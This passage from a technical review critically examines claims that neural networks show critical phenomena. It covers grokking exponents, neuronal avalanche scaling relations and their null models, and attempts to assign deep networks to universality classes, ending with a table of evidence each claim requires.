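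The second row of the matrix has another weakness. After merging, the next-nearest-neighbour coupling is a sum of couplings between neurons that were three to five places apart, so neither K₁ nor K₂ enters it directly (own calculation). The fitted coefficients in that row therefore describe how the more distant couplings happened to vary with K₁ and K₂ during training. Physicists also truncate such maps, but they usually check that the exponents converge as they include more couplings.

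Setting d = 1 is also debatable. The closest 2.5 per cent of neuron pairs are only 2.1 times as strongly coupled as the most distant 2.5 per cent, so the interaction is far from short-range. This makes the assumption behind the Josephson relation doubtful here, even though the direct exponents satisfy the relation quite well.

#### The direct fits

The fits for α, β and γ use different windows, each covering half a decade of distance from epoch 145. The windows for β and γ lie on the same side of the transition but do not overlap. All 30 networks reached 99 per cent test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182, so the fit for β, which starts at epoch 180, mostly describes networks that have already finished grokking.

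A smooth process can produce the same β. Suppose the total squared weight relaxes to a new value after epoch 145, with a time constant of 58 epochs and no singularity. The end points of the window then give an exponent of 0.545, and a straight-line fit on logarithmic axes has an R-squared of about 0.99 (own calculation).

The exponent γ depends heavily on taking epoch 145 as the critical point instead of epoch 118, where the fluctuations peak. Measuring distances from epoch 118 would change the γ given by the end points of the same fitted line from 0.48 to 1.36 (own calculation). In a finite system the peak can lie away from the true critical point, so the gap of 27 epochs doesn't rule out epoch 145. Chen and colleagues could test this explanation by checking whether the gap closes as the modulus grows.

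The direct exponents have no published errors either, and there is no test of how they change with the window. The errors in α and γ can be estimated roughly, because both exponents come from variances over 30 runs. For Gaussian data, such a variance has a relative error of 26 per cent. If the errors at the two ends of the window were independent, each exponent would be uncertain by about 0.3 (own calculation). The true uncertainty is probably smaller, since neighbouring epochs come from the same networks and their errors partly cancel.

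Chen and colleagues' five direct fits are separate, so the scaling relations could fail, which makes checking them a real test. The Rushbrooke sum is 2.119 instead of 2. The two sides of the Josephson relation, dν and 2 − α, are 1.400 and 1.451. The two sides of the Widom relation, β(δ − 1) and γ, are 0.546 and 0.480. These results are encouraging, but without uncertainties on the exponents, we can't tell whether the differences are larger than fitting error would explain.

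The best evidence probably comes from the exponent ν, which does not depend on a fit window in epochs. Chen and colleagues measured how the spread in grokking times, relative to their average, shrinks as the modulus p grows. They also rescaled the accuracy curves for seven moduli, using 350 further runs. The curves collapsed best at ν = 1.50 and the distributions of grokking times at ν = 1.39, which are above and below the derived value of 1.444.

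Even so, the comparison treats the modulus as the system size, although the derivation merges neurons, and the number of neurons is always 500. They also shifted each curve so that its average grokking time was zero, so the collapse tests only the widths. The widths could shrink without a critical point. If the grokking time depended on an average over p independent contributions, its relative spread would fall as p^(−1/2), which corresponds to ν = 2. An average over the roughly p² training examples would give ν = 1 (own calculation). The measured value of 1.4 lies between these.

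Chen and colleagues call their description effective, and they caution that trained networks are not equilibrium samples and that their optimizer's weight decay does not literally act as a field. On this reading, the paper compactly summarizes one network's behaviour in the language of critical phenomena. The case for the exponents would be stronger if they held for other fit windows, more couplings and a different number of neurons.

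### A relation that follows from arithmetic

Researchers who study bursts of neural activity rely on a different relation. An avalanche has a duration T, the number of consecutive time steps with activity, and a size S, the total activity during those steps. They fit three power laws: S^(−τ_s) for the distribution of sizes, T^(−τ_d) for the distribution of durations, and T^γ for the average size of avalanches of a given duration. (This γ is not the susceptibility exponent.) The system passes the test if

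(τ_d − 1)/(τ_s − 1) = γ.

The relation comes from the theory of crackling noise, which covers systems that respond in bursts of all sizes, such as magnets and earthquake faults. The lectures *Crackling Noise and Avalanches* derive it by coarse-graining a system at its critical point. An avalanche of width L then has a size proportional to L^(1/σν) and a duration proportional to L^z, so γ is the combination of critical exponents 1/(σνz), as *Crackling Noise* sets out.

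Many authors treat the relation as a test of criticality. *Self-organized criticality in neural networks from activity-based rewiring* (2020) reports a τ_d of 2.05, a τ_s of 1.61 and a γ of 1.76 for a simulated network that adjusts its own connections. The first two predict a γ of 1.72 ± 0.06 (own calculation), and the paper presents the agreement as a strong sign that the system is critical. The power laws also extended further in larger networks, which is additional evidence of criticality.

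But the relation can hold without a critical point. Suppose that every avalanche of duration T has size c·T^γ. An avalanche is then larger than c·T^γ exactly when it lasts longer than T, so these two events have the same probability. If sizes and durations follow power laws with exponents τ_s and τ_d, the probability of exceeding that size falls as T^(−γ(τ_s − 1)), and the probability of lasting longer than T falls as T^(−(τ_d − 1)). These can be equal for all T only if γ(τ_s − 1) = τ_d − 1, which is the relation. Mariani, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the critical signatures of neural activity*, give an equivalent derivation and point out that the relation may therefore hold in non-critical systems. *On the scaling of avalanche shape and activity power spectrum* (2022) uses nearly the same argument to justify the relation at criticality.

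The relation doesn't require sizes to be exact powers of the duration. If each size is c·T^γ times a random factor whose distribution is the same for all durations and not too heavy-tailed, the factor changes only the constant in front of the power law (own calculation). The relation can fail if the scatter changes with duration, if one of the three curves is not a power law, or if the fits cover ranges that don't correspond.

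Flips of a fair coin can satisfy the relation, even though the coin has no interacting parts. A walk starts at zero and moves up one step for heads and down one for tails. Each excursion away from zero counts as an avalanche, and the area under it is the avalanche's size. Durations have the same exponent as a random walk's return times, 3/2. An excursion's height grows as the square root of its duration T, so its area grows as T^(3/2). The relation then requires τ_s = 4/3, which is the correct value. Beggs (2022), in *Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis*, simulated two billion flips and found exponents of 1.32, 1.49 and 1.50, which satisfy the relation to within 2.9 per cent. After rescaling, the avalanches also had the same average shape at every duration, another common sign of criticality. Beggs notes that the coin does have a kind of critical point, since the power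 laws disappear if it is biased.

### Null models from neuroscience

The case for testing non-critical systems in the same way grew out of brain recordings. Neuroscientists often detect avalanches as peaks in the local field potential, the voltage outside the cells. *Can Power-Law Scaling and Neuronal Avalanches Arise from Stochastic Dynamics?* (Touboul and Destexhe, 2010) analyzed recordings from awake cats. Negative peaks accompany neuron firing, and with a high detection threshold, the sizes of avalanches detected from these peaks looked like a power law on logarithmic axes. So did the sizes of avalanches detected from positive peaks, which had no relation to firing, and from negative peaks whose times Touboul and Destexhe had shuffled at random.

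At this stage, stricter statistical tests distinguished these cases from a critical system, although the surrogates looked critical by eye. When avalanche size was measured as the summed height of the peaks, an exponential fitted better than a power law in a likelihood-ratio test for all the recordings. One power law passed the goodness-of-fit test with a p-value of 0.94, but only because it covered just 4 per cent of the data. A simulated network known to be critical passed clearly, even with no more avalanches than the recordings had.

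Two later models did much better. Touboul and Destexhe (2015), in *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, simulated the Brunel model, a standard network of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, in a regime of irregular bursts. The network was not near a boundary between regimes and recovered from disturbances within milliseconds, whereas a critical system recovers slowly. Sizes and durations nonetheless passed the goodness-of-fit test with p-values of 0.99, and the average shapes collapsed onto a single curve. The same happened when they replaced the network with 2,000 unconnected neurons that shared only a randomly varying firing rate.

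They could calculate the duration exponent for such independent neurons. Let x be the probability that all n neurons are silent in one time step, and let the shared rate change slowly. An avalanche of duration T needs T active steps with a silent one on each side, which has the probability x²·(1 − x)^T. Averaging over the varying rate of a large population contributes a weight proportional to 1/x, so

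p(T) ∝ ∫ x·(1 − x)^T dx = 1/((T + 1)(T + 2)), with x running from 0 to 1.

For long avalanches this falls as T^(−2), as theory predicts for a simple critical system. It is another power law made by averaging exponentials.

These two models did not satisfy the relation between exponents, however. In the Brunel network, γ was 1.50, but the other exponents predicted 2.64. The relation therefore seemed able to distinguish critical systems from systems that only looked critical, and other researchers used it as a test.

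In *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?*, Destexhe and Touboul (2021) then applied the procedure of an influential study of cortical recordings to the same two models. That study had fitted the power laws from the smallest avalanches up to a chosen maximum, sometimes only 15 to 25 time steps, whereas the earlier analysis had aimed at the tails. This change in fit range was enough for the non-critical models to pass. All 32,000 fitted distributions passed the comparison with a log-normal, and the exponents agreed with the relation across a whole region of choices for the two maximum values. Destexhe and Touboul say their models would still fail in very large systems if the tails were fitted.

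The criterion for agreement was also lenient. It required only that a t test on 14 simulations find no significant difference between γ and its predicted value, which is more likely when the exponents are noisier.

Other models satisfy the relation between exponents even without a favorable choice of fit range. Morrell, Nemenman and Sederberg (2023), in *Neural criticality from effective latent variables*, simulated 1,024 unconnected neurons. Each neuron responded to a few slowly varying inputs, called latent variables because an experimenter would not observe them. With five such inputs, γ and its predicted value were both 1.24. With one input that varied over about 5,000 time steps, avalanche sizes did not follow a power law and the relation failed. The relation held once the input varied slowly enough. In a simpler version with a constant input in each segment, γ typically differed from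 its predicted value by less than 0.1 for almost any sensitivity and threshold that produced avalanches.

Mariani and colleagues found something similar in a model whose units share only a varying noise level. They count the relation as satisfied, although γ was 1.21 ± 0.01 and the predicted value was 1.28 ± 0.02, which differ by about three standard errors (own calculation).

| System without a critical network | Fitted γ | Predicted γ | Source |
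|---|---|---|---|
| Brunel network, tails | 1.50 | 2.64 | Touboul and Destexhe |
| Unconnected neurons, shared random rate | 1.4 | 1.9 (own calculation) | Touboul and Destexhe |
| Unconnected units, shared noise level | 1.21 | 1.28 | Mariani and colleagues |
| Unconnected neurons, five latent variables | 1.24 | 1.24 | Morrell and colleagues |
| Unconnected neurons, one faster latent variable | 1.7 | 0.83 | Morrell and colleagues |
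| Fair coin | 1.50 | 1.53 (own calculation) | Beggs |

An exponent near 1.2 also leaves little room for the two sides of the relation to disagree. An avalanche's size is its duration times its average height, so γ is 1 plus the exponent with which average height grows with duration. If height did not grow with duration, sizes and durations would have the same exponent, and both sides of the relation would equal 1. Subtracting 1 from both sides therefore gives a fairer comparison. The two values found by Mariani and colleagues differ by only 6 per cent before the subtraction, but are 0.21 and 0.28 after it (own calculation).

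This may partly explain why γ varies less than τ_s and τ_d across recordings. According to Morrell and colleagues, τ_s and τ_d vary between about 1.5 and 3, while γ stays between about 1.1 and 1.3. The models with latent variables also produce a γ between 1.1 and 1.3 over a wide range of settings, without tuning, although some researchers see the narrow range of γ in recordings as a sign of a common critical state.

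Failing to satisfy the relation isn't decisive either. In simulations in *On the scaling of avalanche shape and activity power spectrum*, size still scaled with duration away from the critical point. When more than 20 per cent of the neurons were inhibitory, the exponents no longer satisfied the relation, but long avalanches had also disappeared, leaving only a short range to fit.

### The replies

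Defenders of criticality in the brain have responded with better statistics and experiments. In *Statistical Analyses Support Power Law Distributions Found in Neuronal Avalanches*, Klaus, Yu and Plenz (2011) re-examined 16 recordings from cultured slices of rat cortex, anaesthetised rats and awake monkeys. A power law fitted the avalanche sizes better than an exponential in every recording. A power law with an exponential cut-off fitted better than a log-normal in all 16, and the difference was significant in 12. The largest avalanches grew with the number of electrodes analysed, and the rescaled distributions collapsed onto a single curve. Shuffling each electrode's activity in time destroyed the power law, which it had not done in the cat recordings.

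This is good evidence that the power laws in these recordings are not an artefact of thresholds and random noise. But shuffling each electrode separately also removes any input that the electrodes share, so the control does not distinguish a critical network from neurons that follow a common latent variable. Klaus and colleagues tested only avalanche sizes, and with 27 to 91 electrodes their fits span at most two orders of magnitude.

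Beggs responds to the models without connections. He accepts that they reproduce the power laws, the shape collapse and the relation between exponents, but argues that they lack three properties of living networks.

Most importantly, the signs of criticality in real tissue depend on connections between neurons. Drugs that block excitatory or inhibitory synapses disrupt the power laws in cortical slices and cultures, and in one experiment the power law began to return when the drug was washed out. Blocking synapses could have no such effect in a model without connections. Beggs adds that living networks transmit the most information near the supposed critical point, and that their activity is correlated over long times. He measures these correlations with the Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 for a process without memory, such as a series of independent coin flips, and between 0.55 and 0.85 in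 recordings from human scalps.

Beggs also disputes that the Brunel model is non-critical. With the external input switched off, he found a transition as inhibition grew stronger. Recovery time and transmitted information peaked when inhibition was about three times as strong as excitation. This shows that the model has something like a critical point. But Touboul and Destexhe found their avalanches with the input switched on and inhibition five times as strong as excitation, so their example can still be non-critical.

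The drug experiments are the strongest part of the reply. They make it very unlikely that an outside source alone produces the avalanches, especially in a slice or culture, which receives no sensory input. They don't exclude latent variables, because Morrell and colleagues allow these to arise from the network's own fluctuations, and blocking synapses would suppress those fluctuations too. Long correlations are weaker evidence, since a slow latent variable also creates correlations up to its time scale. Mariani and colleagues found a possible way to distinguish latent variables from interactions. In their rat recordings, the distance over which activity was correlated grew in proportion to the part of the electrode array they analysed. Their model reproduced the avalanches with shared noise alone, but needed interactions to reproduce the measured correlations.

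Both sides agree that the relation between exponents is not enough on its own to establish criticality. Beggs proposes that researchers first block the source of randomness and then cut the connections, to see which removes the signs of criticality. Experimenters can do this only crudely in a brain, but it is easy in an artificial network, where they can record every unit, delete the connections and replay exactly the same input to the remaining units.

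## Assigning a neural network to a universality class

Assigning a network to a universality class means claiming that it shares its critical exponents with systems made of quite different parts, such as magnets or epidemics. This claim goes beyond showing that the network has a critical point and measuring its exponents well. A correct assignment would be useful because known results about the class would apply to the network. In *Transition of AI Models in dependence of noise*, Seidler and Abel (2025) hoped to measure small models of a class and extrapolate to large ones. They looked for common behaviour among image classifiers, whose accuracy collapses as the pictures get noisier, but lacked the computing power to test enough kinds of model.

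### What membership asserts

Tamai and colleagues give a typical scaling form for their untrained networks. If ρ is the difference between two signals (their order parameter 1 − c), l the number of layers the signals have passed through, and t the distance from the critical point, then

ρ = (κl)^(−β/ν)·f((κl)^(1/ν)·ζt).

Networks in the same class share β, ν and the whole function f, while the constants κ and ζ may differ. Two networks can have matching exponents and still belong to different classes. Tamai and colleagues calculated the constants for infinitely wide, fully connected networks. After rescaling, the theoretical curves for several activation functions (the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input) fell onto a single curve. This is a strong test because there were no free parameters to adjust.

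Physicists explain universality by repeatedly merging sites into blocks, which removes most of a system's details and usually leaves only its dimension, the symmetry of its order parameter and the range of its interactions. These are easy to state for a magnet, but a layer in a fully connected network has no dimension in the usual sense, because every neuron receives signals from all neurons in the layer before and so none is nearer than another. A universality class also corresponds to a fixed point, a description that further merging leaves unchanged, and *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) notes that there is no fundamental reason why networks should have such points. It is also unclear how close to a fixed point a network must be to belong to the class, or whether it would stay that close during training.

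In their pruning study, Pan and colleagues proposed a BKT-like transition partly by analogy with a two-dimensional magnet. They found that the loss falls as a power law in the number of training images, and compared this to the slow decay of the magnet's correlations with distance. But the number of images is not a distance, and the study identifies nothing in the network that corresponds to the vortices (swirls in the magnetic directions of the atoms) whose unbinding causes the magnet's transition.

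Convolutional networks do have a dimension, because their connections are local. Tamai and colleagues compared them with directed percolation, the standard model of activity that spreads to its neighbours and can die out for good. The classes differ enough for a test to tell them apart:

| Untrained network | β | ν | Fall in ρ at the critical point when depth grows tenfold (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
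| Fully connected | 1 | 1 | 10 times |
| Convolutional, two-dimensional | 0.58 | 1.29 | 2.8 times |
| Convolutional, one-dimensional | 0.276 | 1.734 | 1.4 times |

Tamai and colleagues took the exponents for the convolutional networks from earlier work on directed percolation instead of fitting them, and the rescaled curves roughly coincided. This is good evidence that the networks belong to the directed percolation class, although Tamai and colleagues chose the critical values of σ_w, 1.408 and 1.404, to make the curves collapse. The curves also still tilted near the transition, which they attribute to signals that never become exactly equal.

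The class also depends on the number of channels, the parallel sets of signals at each position. The simulations used ten channels in one dimension and five in two. With infinitely many channels, the random fluctuations vanish and the exponents return to their mean-field values. Practical networks usually have far more than ten channels, so they could show mean-field exponents at any realistic depth, even if deeper networks would show directed percolation exponents.

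### Why mean-field exponents identify so little

The most commonly reported avalanche exponents are τ_s = 3/2 for size, τ_d = 2 for duration, and γ = 2 for the growth of size with duration. These are the exponents of the branching process, in which each active unit independently activates others.

di Santo, Villegas and colleagues (2016), in *A simple unified view of branching process statistics*, derive the first of them by counting. Let every active unit have two possible successors, each of which becomes active with probability p. The probability of an avalanche with S active units is the number of trees with S units times the probability of each tree. For large S this gives

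P(S) ∝ S^(−3/2)·[4p(1 − p)]^S.

At p = 1/2 the bracket equals 1 and only the power law remains. The exponent 3/2 comes from the number of possible trees, so it contains no information about what the units are.

di Santo and colleagues show that at least four universality classes have these same exponents when space plays no role: directed percolation, dynamical percolation (where a site cannot become active twice), the voter model and the Manna class of sandpiles. *A universal route from avalanches in mean-field models with random fields* (2025) derives the same branching statistics for a model of magnets and a model of breaking fibres, and approximately for a model of slipping materials. The classes separate only when units interact locally in few dimensions. *Scale Invariant Avalanches* (2011) notes that real two- and three-dimensional systems have exponents that differ from 3/2.

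Almost any spreading process at its critical point should therefore produce the exponents (3/2, 2, 2) in a fully connected network. Finding them supports the claim that activity neither grows nor dies out on average, but it can't distinguish directed percolation from other universality classes.

External input also changes the avalanche exponents continuously. If new activity starts spontaneously at a rate h, avalanches merge and the exponents become τ_s = 3/2 − h/(4μ) and τ_d = 2 − h/(2μ), where μ measures the strength of the noise, while γ stays at 2. For h/μ = 0.4, τ_s and τ_d are 1.4 and 1.8, which still satisfy the relation between avalanche exponents exactly (own calculation). Di Santo and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some careful estimates from cortical recordings differ from 3/2.

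The average shape of an avalanche is another test. Laurson, Illa and colleagues found that it differs between universality classes (*Evolution of the average avalanche shape with the universality class*, 2013). According to di Santo and colleagues, the shape is a parabola for a branching process and a semicircle for the excursions of an ordinary random walk. The two shapes differ most near the ends. A tenth of the way through an avalanche, the semicircle is at 60 per cent of its peak and the parabola is at 36 per cent (own calculation).

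### Avalanches in networks 3,000 layers deep

*Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (revised October 2026) contains the most detailed attempt to assign artificial networks to universality classes by their avalanches. It studies untrained, fully connected networks with 3,000 layers and a width N of between 25 and 1,000 neurons per layer. The weights are Gaussian with variance σ_w²/N, and the activation function is the S-shaped tanh.

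The study sent a random input of fixed strength into the first layer and tracked the typical signal strength from layer to layer. An avalanche lasts as long as the signal stays stronger than the input. Its duration is the number of layers it crosses, and its size is the signal's excess over the input strength, summed over those layers. The team drew new weights after every 5,000 inputs and collected about four million avalanches for each network width.

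Avalanche sizes appeared to follow a power law over more than three decades, and durations over more than two. Extrapolating to infinite width gave τ_s = 1.34 and τ_d = 1.53. At width 1,000, γ was 1.53 from a direct fit and 1.58 ± 0.11 from the collapse of the avalanche shapes, compared with a predicted 1.59. The study assigns the networks to the universality class of Barkhausen noise, for which it cites model exponents of 1.34 and 1.55 and measured exponents of 1.33 ± 0.05 and 1.50 ± 0.07.

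The measured values come from *Playing with universality classes of Barkhausen avalanches* (Bohn, Durin and colleagues, 2018), which compared magnetic films of different structure and thickness. As the title implies, Barkhausen noise does not form a single class, so the name alone doesn't identify which dimension or range of interaction the network is supposed to share.

#### What the scan for straightness does

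The critical variance shifts in finite networks, so the team raised σ_w² slightly above 1. For each width, they tried a range of values and kept the one that made the distributions straightest on logarithmic axes. Because they selected for straightness, it is not evidence for a power law, as with the "most linear" window for loss curves.

At width 1,000, each neuron receives a signal of about 0.003. At that size tanh(x) differs from x by about three parts in a million, so the network is practically linear. Each layer then multiplies the squared signal strength by σ_w² times the average of N squared Gaussian numbers. The logarithm of the squared strength therefore follows a random walk, with one step per layer. The steps have a mean of about σ_w² − 1 − 1/N and a standard deviation of √(2/N). An avalanche is an excursion of this walk above its starting value (own calculation).

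The walk has no drift if σ_w² − 1 = 1/N. If σ_w² is exactly 1, it drifts downwards, and the power law for durations ends at around 4N layers, or 100 layers at width 25 and 4,000 at width 1,000 (own calculation). Finite-size scaling would normally test how this cutoff grows with N, but choosing the straightest plot at every width hides the growth.

However, the scan does not force particular values for the exponents. A driftless walk has the exponents 4/3, 3/2 and 3/2, as in the coin-flip example from neuroscience, and the extrapolated 1.34 and 1.53 are close to the first two. The random walk also explains why γ is a little above 3/2. Avalanche size depends on the signal strength, not its logarithm, so large excursions contribute more. At width 1,000, this raises γ to about 1.6 for durations between 100 and 1,000 layers (own calculation).

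The numbers seem sound, but they follow from multiplying independent random factors and don't require neurons to interact as the parts of a magnet do. The uncertainties of the exponents are also hard to judge, because each batch of 5,000 avalanches passed through the same weights, so the avalanches are not independent.

The study also trained 300-layer networks to classify images. Training began to succeed close to the variance where avalanche size responds most strongly to a change in the weights, with correlations of 98 per cent for handwritten digits and 99 per cent for colour photographs. This is useful in practice because a network this deep is hard to train if the signal fades or saturates on its way through the layers. The result does not depend on the choice between Barkhausen noise and a random walk.

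### A prediction from the activation function

Ghavasieh (2025), in *Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, the work of the first author of the avalanche study, derives the random walk from a more general theory. Let q be the squared signal strength. In a network of finite width, its change from one layer to the next is approximately

Δq = h + rq − aq² + √(2D₁q + 2D₂q²)·η,

where η is a standard Gaussian random number. The activation function, the weights and the biases determine the other constants. For tanh without biases, h = 0, r = σ_w² − 1, D₁ = 0 and D₂ ≈ 1/N.

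The noise term determines the avalanche exponents. If the D₁ part dominates, the noise grows as √q, as in a branching process, and the exponents are (3/2, 2, 2). If D₁ = 0, the noise is proportional to q, so the logarithm of q takes steps of constant typical size, and the exponents are (4/3, 3/2, 3/2). Ghavasieh attributes the earlier tanh results to this second case, and therefore to random-walk excursions.

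Two papers therefore assign the same exponents from the same kind of network to different universality classes, one to Barkhausen noise and the other to random-walk excursions. The measured exponents of Barkhausen noise do not distinguish the two classes, because 4/3 and 3/2 lie within their error bars.

A third classification is based on a different quantity, the steady value of q, which grows in proportion to σ_w² − 1 in an infinitely wide tanh network. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* cites the resulting β = 1, along with the response to biases, as a sign of mean-field directed percolation. But setting rq − aq² to zero gives q = r/a, so any equation with these two terms has β = 1, whatever its noise. According to di Santo and colleagues, the feature that most distinguishes directed percolation from other classes is noise that grows as the square root of activity, and the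 tanh network has no such noise.

For tanh, Ghavasieh explained exponents that were already known, which is weaker evidence than predicting them. But the theory has no adjustable exponents, so the explanation is quite constrained. The theory also gives a value for the critical variance that can be compared with the scan.

| Width N | σ_w² − 1 from the scan | σ_w² − 1 from the theory, 1/N |
|---|---|---|
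| 25 | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| 50 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| 75 | 0.009 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 200 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The two agree within a factor of 2.5 over a 40-fold range of widths (own calculation). The published notation is ambiguous, so the scanned values could refer to either σ_w² or σ_w. If they refer to σ_w, they would double, and the agreement would be about as good. A repeat of the avalanche study could set the variance to 1 + 1/N beforehand and measure the exponents without a scan.

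Ghavasieh made predictions in advance for two invented activation functions, one for each set of exponents, and simulations matched both predictions. But the simulations iterated the equation for q with a finite number of random terms, so they tested the mathematics after the main simplification, not a full network with weight matrices.

The function for the branching case has a more serious problem, which is that it has no real value for almost every x between −0.001 and 0. Its square is 10⁻²⁰ + 0.001x + x² − x⁴/2, which is negative there. Typical signals in that simulation were about 0.00001 in magnitude, so nearly half of them fell in this range (own calculation). The simulation supports the claim that √q noise leads to the exponents (3/2, 2, 2), but it does not show that any usable activation function produces such noise.

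The prediction for the second function, which matches tanh, is sounder. But the paper describes the expected avalanche shape as parabolic, whereas di Santo and colleagues give a semicircle for a random walk. The shape could distinguish the two classes, so it is worth comparing quantitatively.

### Directed percolation in residual networks

The avalanche study assigns a second group of networks, ResNets, to mean-field directed percolation. A ResNet is a convolutional network with shortcuts that carry signals past some layers. The study examined three untrained versions, which had 60, 158 and 464 layers when every operation was counted as a layer. Avalanche durations could therefore span at most 1.8 decades in the smallest network and 2.7 in the largest (own calculation).

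Signal strength varies widely between the operations of a ResNet, so a single threshold would not work. An avalanche was therefore defined as lasting as long as the signal stayed more than n standard deviations above each layer's mean. The exponents were similar for n from 0 to 3, and γ was about 2. According to the study, the power laws and the relation between exponents were weaker than in the first group, and the largest avalanches departed from the trend.

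The case for directed percolation rests mainly on γ ≈ 2, a value that all four classes listed by di Santo and colleagues share when there is no spatial structure. This value also stays the same when outside input shifts τ_s and τ_d. The definition of size may also affect γ. Summing the excess over layers whose fluctuations differ greatly makes γ depend partly on how the designers ordered the layers. Dividing each layer's excess by that layer's standard deviation before summing would test for this.

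The three versions differ in design as well as depth, so they don't form a series of sizes for finite-size scaling. The October revision adds a control parameter, the scale factor in the layers that normalise the signal. Normalised avalanche size changes sharply near a scale of 1, where earlier work found that performance begins to suffer. This is better evidence for some kind of transition, but the study reports no exponents that would identify its universality class.

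### Avalanches in gradients

The studies discussed so far follow signals through untrained networks. In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) looked for avalanches in the gradients during training. Wang trained networks of eight sizes, from 81 to 2,001 parameters (1.4 decades), to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on.

The avalanches come from an added procedure modelled on an earthquake simulation:

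1. Place the gradients of all parameters on the nodes of an artificial graph.
2. Set the threshold at the 90th percentile of their absolute values.
3. Let each node above the threshold pass 30 per cent of its gradient to its neighbours.
4. Repeat until no node exceeds the threshold, or for at most 20 rounds.
5. Count all the transfers. The total is the avalanche's size.

Wang fitted the largest avalanche as a power of the number of parameters, s_max ∝ N^D, and found D = 1.00 ± 0.02 with an R-squared of 1.00. Replacing the gradients with independent Gaussian random numbers gave D = 0.99 ± 0.01.

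The threshold accounts for most of this. By definition, a tenth of the parameters exceed it in the first round, so every avalanche contains at least N/10 transfers. That is 8 parameters in the smallest network and 200 in the largest, and these two numbers alone give an exponent of 1.00 (own calculation). D differs from 1 only if the number of transfers per parameter changes with network size. An R-squared near 1 is therefore almost no evidence of criticality, and Wang agrees that a D near 1 is not evidence in itself.

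#### The shift from 0.90 to 1.20

Wang's main claim is that D rises during training, from 0.90 ± 0.02 before the networks learned the task to 1.20 ± 0.02 afterwards. Wang interprets this as a phase transition in which gradients become strongly correlated, and as a sign of self-organised criticality. Wang leaves the universality class open, as Bi and colleagues did for their own grokking experiment.

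An exponent of 0.90 means that transfers per parameter fall by 27 per cent from the smallest network to the largest, while an exponent of 1.20 means that they rise by 90 per cent (own calculation). This change in the exponent is unlikely to be sampling noise, since the bootstrap distributions do not overlap and the separation remains when any one network size is left out. It is harder to establish whether correlations caused the change.

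Avalanche size also depends on how unequal the gradients are. A node just above the threshold makes one transfer before it falls below, while a node at ten times the threshold makes seven, ignoring what each receives from its neighbours (own calculation). If learning makes gradients more unequal in large networks than in small ones, D will rise even without any correlation between parameters. Shuffling the recorded gradients among the nodes would test for this, because it keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Gaussian random numbers cannot, because the shape of their distribution is fixed.

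The Gaussian control also uses the average avalanche, while D for the trained networks uses the largest avalanche in each epoch. The choice of statistic affects the exponent, since using the average on the training data gave 1.15 ± 0.06.

Networks of different sizes learned XOR between epochs 12 and 134 of a 500-epoch run, and Wang recorded gradients every ten epochs. A network that learned at epoch 12 therefore has only two snapshots from before that point, one of them from the start of training. The later phase takes up at least 73 per cent of every run. Wang describes the overall value of 1.00 as a time average of the two phases, but an average weighted by the length of each phase would be at least 1.12 (own calculation).

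XOR has only four possible inputs, and the networks were trained and tested on all four. This is not grokking in the usual sense, because there were no new examples to which the networks could generalise late. Wang acknowledges this and regards the setup as a way to isolate the change in the gradients. Taken alone, though, the experiment shows the sudden learning of a small task.

#### The same method on transformers

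In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, Wang (2026) trained small transformers to add modulo 59 on 80 per cent of the possible sums and tested them on the other 20 per cent. The six sizes spanned 1.2 decades. This time D fell from 1.12 ± 0.02 before grokking to 0.92 ± 0.02 after it.

Wang argues that the opposite directions strengthen the case, because D passes through 1 in both tasks and this value may attract the training process. But the threshold by itself also produces D = 1. Any system that moves from one side of 1 to the other must cross it, and a theory that allows either direction is harder to refute.

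D also does not cross 1 exactly at the transition. At grokking, it was already 0.89 ± 0.03, and for addition modulo 47 it was 0.91 ± 0.03. The crossing appears only when Wang measures time relative to each run's grokking epoch. Wang attributes its absence in ordinary training time to mixing networks that grok at very different epochs.

In the XOR study, the procedure altered the gradients that trained the network, rotating them by about 30 degrees on average. Wang therefore repeated both tasks with unaltered gradients and calculated the avalanches separately. Near the transition, D changed by up to 0.14 for modular addition and 0.11 for XOR. Wang considers this small, but the D values for the two phases of modular addition are only 0.12 and 0.08 from 1, so a change of 0.14 could move either value to the other side of 1.

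The second control used transformers that never grokked. Their D stayed above 1 throughout, and at epoch 100 it was 1.75, compared with 1.02 for those that later grokked. This is the most interesting result of the two studies because it suggests that D could predict grokking early. The comparison would be fairer if both groups had the same widths, since the failed runs covered all available widths and the successful ones only six. Early prediction would be useful even if D reflected unequal gradients and no critical point existed.

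### Criticality without a class

*Critical dynamics governs deep learning* makes a more limited claim about universality classes than the avalanche studies do, but it covers far more trained networks. It measured, in 80 image classifiers, how fast small differences grow from layer to layer and how average output activity compares with average input activity. More accurate networks tended to be closer to the point where signals neither grow nor fade, though signals grew in all of them. The study reports no avalanche exponents and names no specific class. Its two measurements could not identify one, because every branching process is balanced between growth and decay at its critical point, whatever its other properties.

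The study does fit one exponent, in untrained networks with 25 to 1,600 neurons per layer. The critical coupling strength falls with width roughly as N^(−0.545). This resembles the shift of a critical point in finite-size scaling, but most of it comes from how the weights are scaled. The avalanche studies in effect divide the weights by √N, but this study did not. A neuron with N independent inputs receives a total input that grows as √N, so the weights must shrink as N^(−1/2) to keep the signal steady (own calculation). Only the small difference between 0.545 and 0.5 could reflect the transition, and separating it from fitting error would require repeating the fit with properly scaled weights.

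## What evidence each kind of claim needs

For each claim on the ladder, the table lists what to measure, which alternative to rule out, and which result would refute the claim.

| Claim | What to measure | Rival to exclude | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula summarises the data | Residuals over a stated range, and noise from repeated runs | A curve with a bend large enough to matter | Patterned residuals larger than the error the user can accept |
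| It predicts larger networks | Losses of larger held-out models, against a forecast recorded beforehand | Other formulas with as many constants | A miss outside the stated interval, or a rival that forecasts clearly better |
| The exponent has a definite value | The exponent under different windows, noise models and training choices | A curve whose local slope keeps changing | Drift larger than the stated error |
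| The system is critical | The order parameter and its fluctuations at several sizes, with many runs at each | A smooth crossover, and a null model without a critical point | Fluctuations that level off with size, or a null model that passes the same tests |
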